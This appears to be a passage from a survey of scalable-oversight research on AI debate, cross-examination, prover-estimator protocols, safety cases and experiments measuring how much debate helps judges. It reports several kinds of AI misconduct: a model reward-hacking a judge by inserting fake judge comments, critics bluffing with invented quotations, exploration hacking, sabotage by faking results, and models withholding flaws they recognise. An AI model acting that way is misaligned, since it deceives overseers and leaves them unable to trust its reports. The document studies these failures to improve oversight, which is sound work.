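A theorem from 1992 had already shown that a single powerful prover can convince a weak judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues explain that this result no longer holds when part of the computation queries a black box, such as a person's judgement. The result for debate still holds in that case, which is the theoretical reason for having a second AI.

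Cross-examination makes debate more powerful. The judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. Doing this with a language model only requires removing the earlier messages before asking the next question.

Cross-examination also saves the judge a lot of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob named, one for Alice's result, and two for the inputs to that step. The theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge's confidence in the other steps depends on Bob having checked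 them.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest AI can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However long the task, a debate needs only a fixed amount of human judgement to verify a solution that "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify. Of the theoretical results so far, this comes closest to meeting the criterion's clause about unlimited reflection.

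In one of their examples, a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice records her grounds for every decision. When she excludes a study for a clear methodological flaw, she must also estimate what share of people would agree that it has one, say three-quarters. Bob can stop the process at any step he thinks is wrong. If he stops it here, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three-quarters.

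A fixed number of judgements can still be large. When people's answers vary, the number depends on K, which measures how strongly the final result responds to small shifts in human opinion. With K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The constants in proofs like this are rarely chosen to be small, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

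The requirement to write everything down is a more serious limitation. Alice must produce a complete argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end. For the software change, that means documenting every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. It would be much less work for Alice to state a few main claims and expand only those that Bob disputes, as in the prime-counting debate, but a dishonest Alice can exploit that freedom.

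### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob must choose a range to dispute, which Alice then divides into ten smaller ranges. Both can quickly learn from the Miller–Rabin test that x isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false, but he can't tell which.

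This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. If Bob guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right range in each round, so after five rounds he has chosen correctly every time in only one debate out of 100,000. In this case he could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test instead, but in general he may have no such shortcut. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

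In this example, debate may fail to meet the criterion. Both AIs know that x isn't prime, and a judge who also knew this would reject Alice's answer. But the judge of the debate may accept it because Bob can't point to the mistake.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. Her reward grows with the size of his error, provided she gets the direction right. Human judgement decides the last round.

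Suppose again that Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. She earns almost nothing, so she no longer has a reason to obfuscate.

Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Alice's conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can give the same estimates and insist that one subclaim must be false. Each estimate is again off by only ten points, so an honest Alice also earns little. The protocol can't distinguish her argument from the dishonest one, and it rejects both.

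An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. For Alice's ten-part argument, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the contrasting example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, and they suggest leaving these to proof-checking software.

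Stability also makes training practical. With ten subclaims in each of five rounds, an AI that guessed where the flaw was would succeed once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates (4⁵) to get a useful signal.

The theorem for training assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. If Alice then can't do noticeably better with any other strategy, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a chosen error level. For ε = 1%, that is more than 95%. But the conditions are strict. At that error level, with ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, at most about 2.4 questions in a million may lack a stable argument, and no more than that may have an argument with parts Alice can't answer.

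Bob may also need a lot of computation. The upper bound on his computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof that a good enough Bob exists constructs him using the correct answers, which developers don't have, so they would have to hope that training finds him. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three additional authors found and repaired by redefining stability.

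### Which verdict the theorems guarantee

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. A proof that debate works therefore shows that it reproduces the conclusion people would reach by patiently checking a complete argument. If nearly everyone misreads a confusing clause as harmless, "harmless" counts as the right answer, even though an informed judge with unlimited time to reflect would reconsider that answer.

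The theorems also concern the answer to a question, not the AI's reasons for giving it. If the question is whether the user now has two cinema tickets, an AI that hacked the ticketing system can win the debate honestly by answering yes. To get the informed judge's verdict, the developer would have to ask whether someone who understood all the AI's reasons would approve of what it did. Bob would then need access to those reasons, and the argument would have to express them in steps people can check.

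Where this is possible and the human answers are good, doubly-efficient debate would meet the criterion on every question it covers, provided the honest side follows the strategy in the proof. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over questions. It gives the AI an incentive to answer most questions correctly, but the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

### A safety case that allows some errors

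The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked out how a developer could use an average guarantee. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, an AI company uses an AI to do research, and the danger is that the AI sabotages the work, for instance by faking results. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre.

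The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the AI close to the game's global equilibrium, where no other strategy would earn it much more.
2. Near that equilibrium, the AI makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. An AI with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

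This standard differs from DeepMind's. In terms of the three ways of measuring the gap, it limits errors on the outputs that the trained AI actually produces, and it tolerates some bad ones. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and on average ten of them, or 1%, are bad. That leaves a comfortable margin if sabotage takes 50 well-chosen bad actions, but none if it takes five. An average of 1% could also come from 99 perfect runs and one run in which every action is bad. Buhl and colleagues therefore need the AI to be unable to coordinate its errors across runs.

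To support the claim about mistakes, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that would be impractical to run. M explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge, or an AI that simulates one, about each line of argument. Like the informed judge, M examines arguments thoroughly, but it doesn't necessarily draw on the same knowledge. It can't use knowledge that nobody can put into an argument, and they worry that good taste in research may be knowledge of this kind. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, although the criterion covers those questions.

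M gives correct answers only if the human input is good. Random errors in that input should cancel out during training, but systematic ones don't. The developer must therefore show that people's shared errors are limited and that any simulated judge predicts people accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they conclude that current techniques don't support a strong argument.

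### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

Irving, a co-author of the sketch, has proposed a way to tolerate some systematic errors. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then write a rule that rejects the human answers to at most a fraction ε of questions, and replace those answers with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives that many errors.

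Whether people answer nearly all questions correctly depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people correctly answer 99% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters may steer towards very strange questions, which might all fall within the remaining 1%. People would then be wrong in every debate, even though the assumption about ordinary questions was true. Developers could instead count the questions on which trained debates end. They can observe these questions, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

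The computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known correct answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with more time, and use them to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the AI stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how much error the method can have and still be useful, but not how much error people make. If the limit is 1% and people are wrong 3% of the time, the guarantee fails and developers can't tell from the procedure that it has.

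Dai also suspected that even a small ε might give Bob too much power. He imagined replacing the human with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs ever stop running. In a debate about one program, Bob could reject every answer relevant to it, because these are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. The same could happen with human judges. If fewer than 1% of ordinary questions concern patent law, an ε of 1% lets Bob reject every human answer about it. Alice would then lose any debate about patent law that depended on human judgement, however good her argument was.

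### Whether debate assumes alignment

When DeepMind announced its 2025 paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a commenter objected that amplified oversight seems to assume what it is supposed to achieve. The commenter argued that developers could get a useful debate only if they could already give an AI the goal of finding the truth.

A DeepMind researcher replied that the rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy, so the debaters don't need to start out with honesty as a goal. The theorems assume that the models are capable enough, but not that they are well-intentioned. The researcher added that the theorems often show only that honesty is a winning strategy, not that it is the only one, and that training can produce behaviour that differs from the equilibrium.

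This answers the objection as the commenter put it, but if honesty is only one of several winning strategies, an AI trained to win may have learned another. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate is stronger because it covers every approximate equilibrium, but it holds only under its strict conditions. The debaters' motives also matter during training. Buhl and colleagues warn of exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument because he doesn't want people to know about it. Debate needs AIs that try to win, even if they don't want to tell the truth, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they will try.

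The two also disagreed about whether debate can assume a judge who wants the truth. The DeepMind researcher accepted that it does and didn't see why that was a problem. The commenter agreed for human judges but called it "a wild assumption" for AI ones. In its paper, DeepMind suggests using the previous, already aligned generation of AI to judge the next. The commenter replied that no model is fully aligned yet, and that each generation would probably be less aligned than its judge. The researcher thought each generation could be more or less aligned than its judge, because a more capable model is better at finding situations in which its successor would misbehave. Neither offered evidence. DeepMind expects most of its feedback to come from AI judges, so the commenter's worry applies to most of it.

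### Checking a single model

Chen and colleagues would rather use a single AI, because they consider it risky to assume that one of two debaters is truthful. A single AI can't efficiently prove every result that depends on human judgement, because some results change if even one human answer changes, so the judge would have to check every answer. They therefore consider robust tasks, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. They argue that this requirement is natural, since a conclusion that depends on one fallible answer isn't worth much.

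In one of their protocols, the AI records every question it would have asked a person and the answer it expects. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the answers later. It also proves that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion. The judge then picks entries at random and puts the questions to real people. Suppose the task tolerates 1% wrong answers. If the AI's conclusion is false, more than 1% of its recorded answers must be wrong, and the chance that 200 random checks miss them all is less than 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Repeating the procedure lowers that chance.

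*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which is possible because the overseer controls the computer. The overseer saves the AI's state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The AI can't adapt its answer to earlier questions because it doesn't remember them, unless it can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't reset. In a test, a small image classifier stood in for the human judge. The largest task would have required about 67 million calls to the classifier, but the overseer typically needed about 76 across all task sizes. That number of checks can be enough only for tasks that tolerate a large share of wrong answers, and it is still an open question whether real oversight tasks do.

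The person checking may also make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues include this in their theory of dialogue between a person and a language model. The person repeatedly asks for details and checks them, accepting the claim after enough successful checks and rejecting it after any failure. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and any bad schedule would break at least 10% of the requirements. If the organiser checks requirements at random and makes a mistake in 1% of checks, a bad schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 91%, so the chance of accepting it after 32 checks is below 5%. But a perfect schedule passes all 32 checks only about 72% of the time, because the organiser could wrongly reject it at any check.

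Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency", because the organiser never learns how the AI made the schedule. Verifiability is enough if the only question is whether the schedule has conflicts. An informed judge would also want to know whether the AI got a room by cancelling someone else's booking.

All of these methods for checking a single model require people to know what to check. Chen and colleagues assume that the judge has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to carry it out. They leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do. For example, the experts who watched AlphaGo play Move 37 could not have written down the computation that found it.

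## Testing against a judge who was given the hidden information

Theorems about ideal debaters don't show how much debate helps a real judge. In the experiment that comes closest to measuring this, two debaters read a long story and argue over a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments and a few quotations. Someone who has read the whole story serves as the informed judge.

The main obstacle to testing the criterion is that nobody can list all the reasons for a large model's output, let alone teach them to a person. This design avoids that obstacle because the story contains everything relevant that the debaters know and the judge doesn't. Researchers can therefore produce an informed judge by giving someone the story to read. That person's ability to reflect is limited, but few questions about a short story require unlimited reflection.

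### The procedure

1. Choose questions that people can answer after reading the text but not before. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, the set of story questions that Bowman and colleagues also used. Researchers keep the questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader without a time limit got right. The judge sees the right answer and a tempting wrong one.
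2. Measure the uninformed judge, who sees only the question and the two answers. The score should be close to 50%. If it is much higher, the wording may give the answer away, or a model acting as judge may have met the story in training.
3. Measure the assisted judge, who follows a debate between two debaters with the full story, one defending each answer. Software marks which of their quotations really appear in the text.
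4. Measure the informed reader, who should be as able as the judge and who answers the same questions with the whole story and no debate.
5. Compute the gap recovered, the share of the distance from the uninformed judge to the informed reader that the debate closed.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured all three accuracies with language models as judges. The uninformed judge was right 48% of the time. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy rose to 75.6%, and a judge with the full story reached 92.5%. The debate therefore added 27.6 points, where reading the story added 44.5. The gap recovered is

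(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5, or about 62%.

The experiment also tested consultancy, in which an adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge's accuracy was 54%, which closed only 13% of the gap between a judge without the hidden information and one who had it.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often the overseer's verdicts match the informed judge's. Here, the judge who followed the debate and the judge who read the story could have disagreed on between 17% and 32% of the questions. Comparing their verdicts question by question would give the exact figure.

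A pilot study in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) shows how to run this test with people. Judges gave a verdict based on arguments and quotations alone, then looked at the story for up to five minutes and judged again. The researchers used the pilot to select good judges and set time limits. With no limit on reading time, the same design would show how often judges change their minds once they are informed. It would also fit DeepMind's criterion if read literally, with the informed judge being the same overseer after learning more. But someone who has just followed a debate may read the story with one side's case in mind.

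### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers wrote a short argument for each answer, supported by quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the story and the quotations. Showing them the arguments as well did not raise accuracy further, which was 71.7%.

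In the two-turn experiment, writers also rebutted each other's arguments, and 16 selected judges had five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% with both rounds of arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither experiment included an informed reader. But because the arguments didn't improve accuracy, the gap recovered would be zero or negative whatever such a reader scored.

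Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely and used better debaters. Most of their 19 participants had competitive debating experience. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

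When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and often repeated itself. As a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, it deceived the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Consultancy can therefore look safe only because the consultant isn't yet good at deceiving people.

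Khan and colleagues got much better debates from GPT-4-Turbo by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a second model found most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the hope that the side telling the truth has an advantage when both sides are equally skilled. But the method only selected from arguments the model would already produce, so it was a much weaker test of the judge than training the debaters would be.

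The table shows the gap recovered in both studies. The 2023 figures come from Michael and colleagues and the 2024 figures from Khan and colleagues.

| Judge and source of help | Uninformed | Assisted | Informed | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: person, human debaters | about 50% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
| 2023: person, human consultant | about 50% | 74% | 92.5% | 56% |
| 2023: person, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 78% | 92.5% | 66% |
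| 2023: person, GPT-4 consultant | about 50% | 80% | 92.5% | 71% |
| 2024: model, model debaters | 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |
| 2024: model, model consultant | 48% | 54% | 92.5% | 13% |
| 2024: person, model debaters | 60% | 88% | 89% or more | 70% to 97% |
| 2024: person, model consultant | 60% | 78% | 89% or more | 45% to 62% |

Only the model judges in the 2024 study were compared with an informed reader tested in the same study. The 2023 rows also show 92.5%, but this is a coincidence. Michael and colleagues estimated the 2023 figure by asking debaters how often the official answer was really correct, so it reflects the quality of the questions more than a reader's ability. The 89% used for human judges in the 2024 study comes from the people who tested QuALITY's hard questions when the dataset was created. They chose among four answers instead of two, and the 2024 study used only questions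 that all of them had answered correctly, so informed readers would probably have scored higher. If they had scored 100%, debate would have recovered 70% of the gap for human judges instead of 97%.

Small samples add more uncertainty. The 84% accuracy for human debaters comes from 154 debates, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way. Even if the other two accuracies were exactly right, the share of the gap recovered could be anywhere from about 66% to 94%.

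*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) extended this work by training a model on its own hidden-text debates, using a judge model's preferences between speeches. Shah and colleagues describe the result as a modest improvement in judge accuracy of about 4%. Four points would be about 9% of the 44.5-point gap Khan and colleagues measured.

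Arnesen and colleagues also introduced a comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge hears from a separate consultant for each answer and neither consultant replies to the other. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this was the strongest alternative to debate that they tried. A tester should include it because a judge might benefit from hearing both sides even if the rebuttals are useless.

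The hidden-text design is still used. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses it to compare debate strategies and measures judges against QuALITY's answer key.

The other study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, covered a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. On many of them, nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge for the answer.

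### When the judge lacks skill instead of information

When a text is hidden from the judge, the debaters can easily help by quoting it. One accurate quotation may settle why an alien ship wants its passengers unharmed, and the judge can understand the quotation as well as the debaters can. A judge who lacks skill, however, already has all the relevant material but can't use it. Suppose one debater says that a program fails when its input is an empty list, and the other denies it. To find out who is right, the judge has to trace what the program does, which the judge may be unable to do.

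The early experiments with QuALITY fit this explanation, since judges who could search the story benefited from quotations but not from arguments. But debate also helps in ways other than finding evidence. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible if a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and failed.

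When debaters are more skilled than the judge, researchers can't easily create an informed judge for comparison, because they can't give someone the debaters' skill the way they can give someone a story to read. They usually compare the judge's answers with an answer key instead. This can be a higher standard, since the AI may not know the right answer either.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used an answer key in this way and had no informed judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another instance of that model, said whether it agreed. A weaker model, acting as judge, then saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

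Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more valuable improvement for training, where overrating a solution usually does more harm than underrating it.

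A pair's success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, neither condition held, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. The difference in general ability didn't explain which pairs benefited. In one successful pair from the Qwen family, the debater solved 73.7% of the programming problems and the judge 65.2%. The gap was almost the same in an unsuccessful pair of OpenAI's open models, which solved 67.7% and 59.0%.

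This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a reliable rule. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, so the experiment tests the value of a second opinion more than the value of an opponent who must attack. Still, before relying on a debate, developers can use problems with known answers to measure whether the critic judges solutions better than the judge does. They may also be able to save money by stopping after one critique, since it produced nearly all of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

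### Why neither kind of gap resembles a superhuman system

Shah and colleagues see something useful in both designs. Hiding a text gives a clear experimental version of the intrinsic reasons behind an AI's output and leaves the judge able to reason normally. But besides having extra information, a superhuman AI might reason better than its overseer and be more persuasive. In a hidden-text experiment, once the judge has the crucial passage, no gap in ability prevents the judge from understanding it.

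Using a weaker model as the judge captures some of these other differences. However, the model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and training on them would then teach the debaters little. The difference between a small model and a large one may also be unlike the difference between a person and a superhuman AI. People reason well but have limited patience and attention, whereas a weak model will read as many transcripts as it is given but may not understand them.

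Choosing the task is also hard. Debate adds nothing on a task so simple that ordinary human feedback already works well, but on a task that is too complex, current models debate so badly that training never gets started.

A good result in a test with a hidden text probably overstates how well oversight would work with superhuman systems, because the test leaves out every advantage the AI has except information. A poor result with a weak model as judge doesn't show that debate would fail with human judges. Shah and colleagues cite an idea from Irving and Askell (2019) that debate may help only judges above some minimum level of ability. If so, a weak model could be below that level and a person above it, and only experiments with people would show whether people are above it.

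In one such experiment, by Rein in 2024, models debated about code before human judges with no coding experience. The results were mostly negative. Later trials have been more encouraging, but they concern factual claims that a layperson can understand.

### Trials with human judges in 2025 and 2026

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, talked to either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then judged the claim again. The debaters and the consultant could cite relevant reference sources.

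Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after). But consultants influenced judges more than the average change suggests. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49% of the time.

This study had no informed judge. It scored participants against labels that experts had checked against scientific articles. If those labels are treated as a judge who is always right, debate recovered

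(70.1 − 63.2) / (100 − 63.2) = 6.9 / 36.8, or about 19% of the gap.

This is a minimum, because the gap to close would be smaller if the informed reader made some mistakes. That reader might make quite a few, since people with strong views don't always change them after seeing the evidence. Researchers could measure how accurate informed readers are by giving some participants the debaters' sources and plenty of time to read them.

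In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false. The study used an answer key, with no hidden text or informed judge. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment.

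In the basic version, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy didn't raise it. Debate closed about 28% of the gap between the judges' initial accuracy and the answer key. But the judges began below 50% because the researchers had chosen about half of them for holding a false belief about the subject. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gone from 41.3% to 50%, more than half of the improvement. The final score is still a poor basis for training an AI, because more than two in five verdicts were wrong.

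Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had gained from reading the debate. Across the debate and discussion versions, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A developer could use only the confident verdicts, but would then get no feedback on the questions people find hardest.

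The same debates gave mixed results when models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved, and one fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results matter for DeepMind's plans, which rely on AI judges for most feedback. But the stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than a person did. Rahman and colleagues found that models prompted to act like particular people were more accurate after debates than people were, at 78.5% against 70.1%. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer can't use an AI judge's accuracy without a debate to predict how well it will use one.

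### Training debaters by reinforcement learning

In most of these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts, although they would if a developer used debate to train an AI.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

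Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It declared problems flawed and inserted comments written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as at the start, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

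At its best, the model trained with debate solved 74.74% of new problems, compared with 72.63% for the model trained without it. Another copy, trained on the correct answers, reached 77.30%. The gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67, or about 45%.

This figure isn't comparable with the 62% from the hidden-text experiment. It measures how well the trained model solves problems, as in weak-to-strong generalisation, not the quality of the judge's feedback. Its upper reference point is training on correct answers, and the experiment had no informed judge. The whole gap was also less than five points wide. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

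When the critic could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained without such restrictions will by default learn to exploit the judge.

They also made the judge weaker by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals useless, but their models weren't trained to debate, and rebuttals presumably help more against a critic that has learned to lie.

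A model can improve even while the feedback it receives gets worse. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training made the solver more accurate even though the critic was learning to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A developer who looked only at the solver's accuracy would have thought that oversight was improving. To test oversight, the developer would have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of an informed judge at several points during training. Hidden-text tasks make this practical because the developer can give the same judge the full text each time and count how many verdicts change.

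## Testing whether the AI's knowledge reaches the overseer

An overseer can give poor feedback because the AI noticed a problem but didn't mention it. Outside hidden-text debates, researchers have no record of what a model knows, so to show that it withheld something, they must first establish that it knew it. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge makes this hard in theory. In practice, researchers either test what a model can recognise or supply the knowledge themselves, by planting a flaw in work the model reviews or by training it to keep a secret.

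### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't name

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared the flaws a model could recognise with those it could point out. The researchers trained five language models of differing ability to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The models also learned to judge whether a summary had any flaws and to write a critique naming one. Because each model learned all three tasks together, the researchers expected it to know as much when it wrote critiques as when it wrote summaries.

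To put the three skills on one scale, the researchers measure how much each can improve the model's own work. The model writes two summaries, and the researchers keep one. For generation, G, they choose at random, which gives the model's ordinary quality. For discrimination, D, they keep the summary that the model rates as less likely to be flawed. For critique, C, the model criticises both summaries, a person decides whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious flaw. D is higher than C if the model can tell good summaries from bad ones better than a person can with the help of its critiques.

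Suppose half of a model's summaries are flawed. A random pair has a 25% chance of containing two sound summaries and a 50% chance of containing one of each. A model that recognises every flaw always picks the sound summary from a mixed pair, so D is 25% + 50% = 75%. If the model names only 40% of the flaws in its critiques, researchers can identify the sound summary in 40% of the mixed pairs and have to pick at random in the rest. They therefore choose the sound summary in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of mixed pairs, so C is 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 60%. The 15-point gap comes from flaws that the model detected but did not name.

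| Invented model | G | D | C | D − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every flaw and names every flaw | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Recognises every flaw and names 40% of them | 50% | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Recognises 40% of flaws and names all of those | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A gap of zero is therefore no proof of good oversight, since a model that misses most flaws can have one too.

In the real experiment, D exceeded C on summaries, and the gap was about the same for weak and strong models. Stronger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their critiques showed no sign of catching up with what they could recognise. The gap was also positive on a logic puzzle, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. It can be negative because a person checks each critique, so a model can guess at a flaw and let the person confirm it, but the model gets no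 such help with recognition.

A positive gap is ambiguous too, since a model might give a summary a low rating because its style resembles a careless writer's, without having found any flaw it could report. Saunders and colleagues also note that their approach doesn't deal with problems a model can't put into words.

The test's most serious weakness is that it relies on people to decide which summaries are flawed. If they regularly overlook some kind of flaw, a model that finds it gets no higher D or C. A model that had learned to predict the labellers' verdicts, like the human simulator in the diamond vault example, would call such summaries flawless and write no critique of them. Its D and C would agree, so the test would not reveal a problem.

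Even so, the comparison is worth making before a debate, because a critic's superior judgement is useful only for the errors it names.

### Planting flaws for reviewers to find

If reviewers report more faults when an AI helps them, the AI may have informed them or just persuaded them to complain. Saunders and colleagues found that labellers who saw eight AI-written critiques of each summary criticised 78% of the model's summaries, against 54% for labellers working alone, but some of the extra criticisms were trivial.

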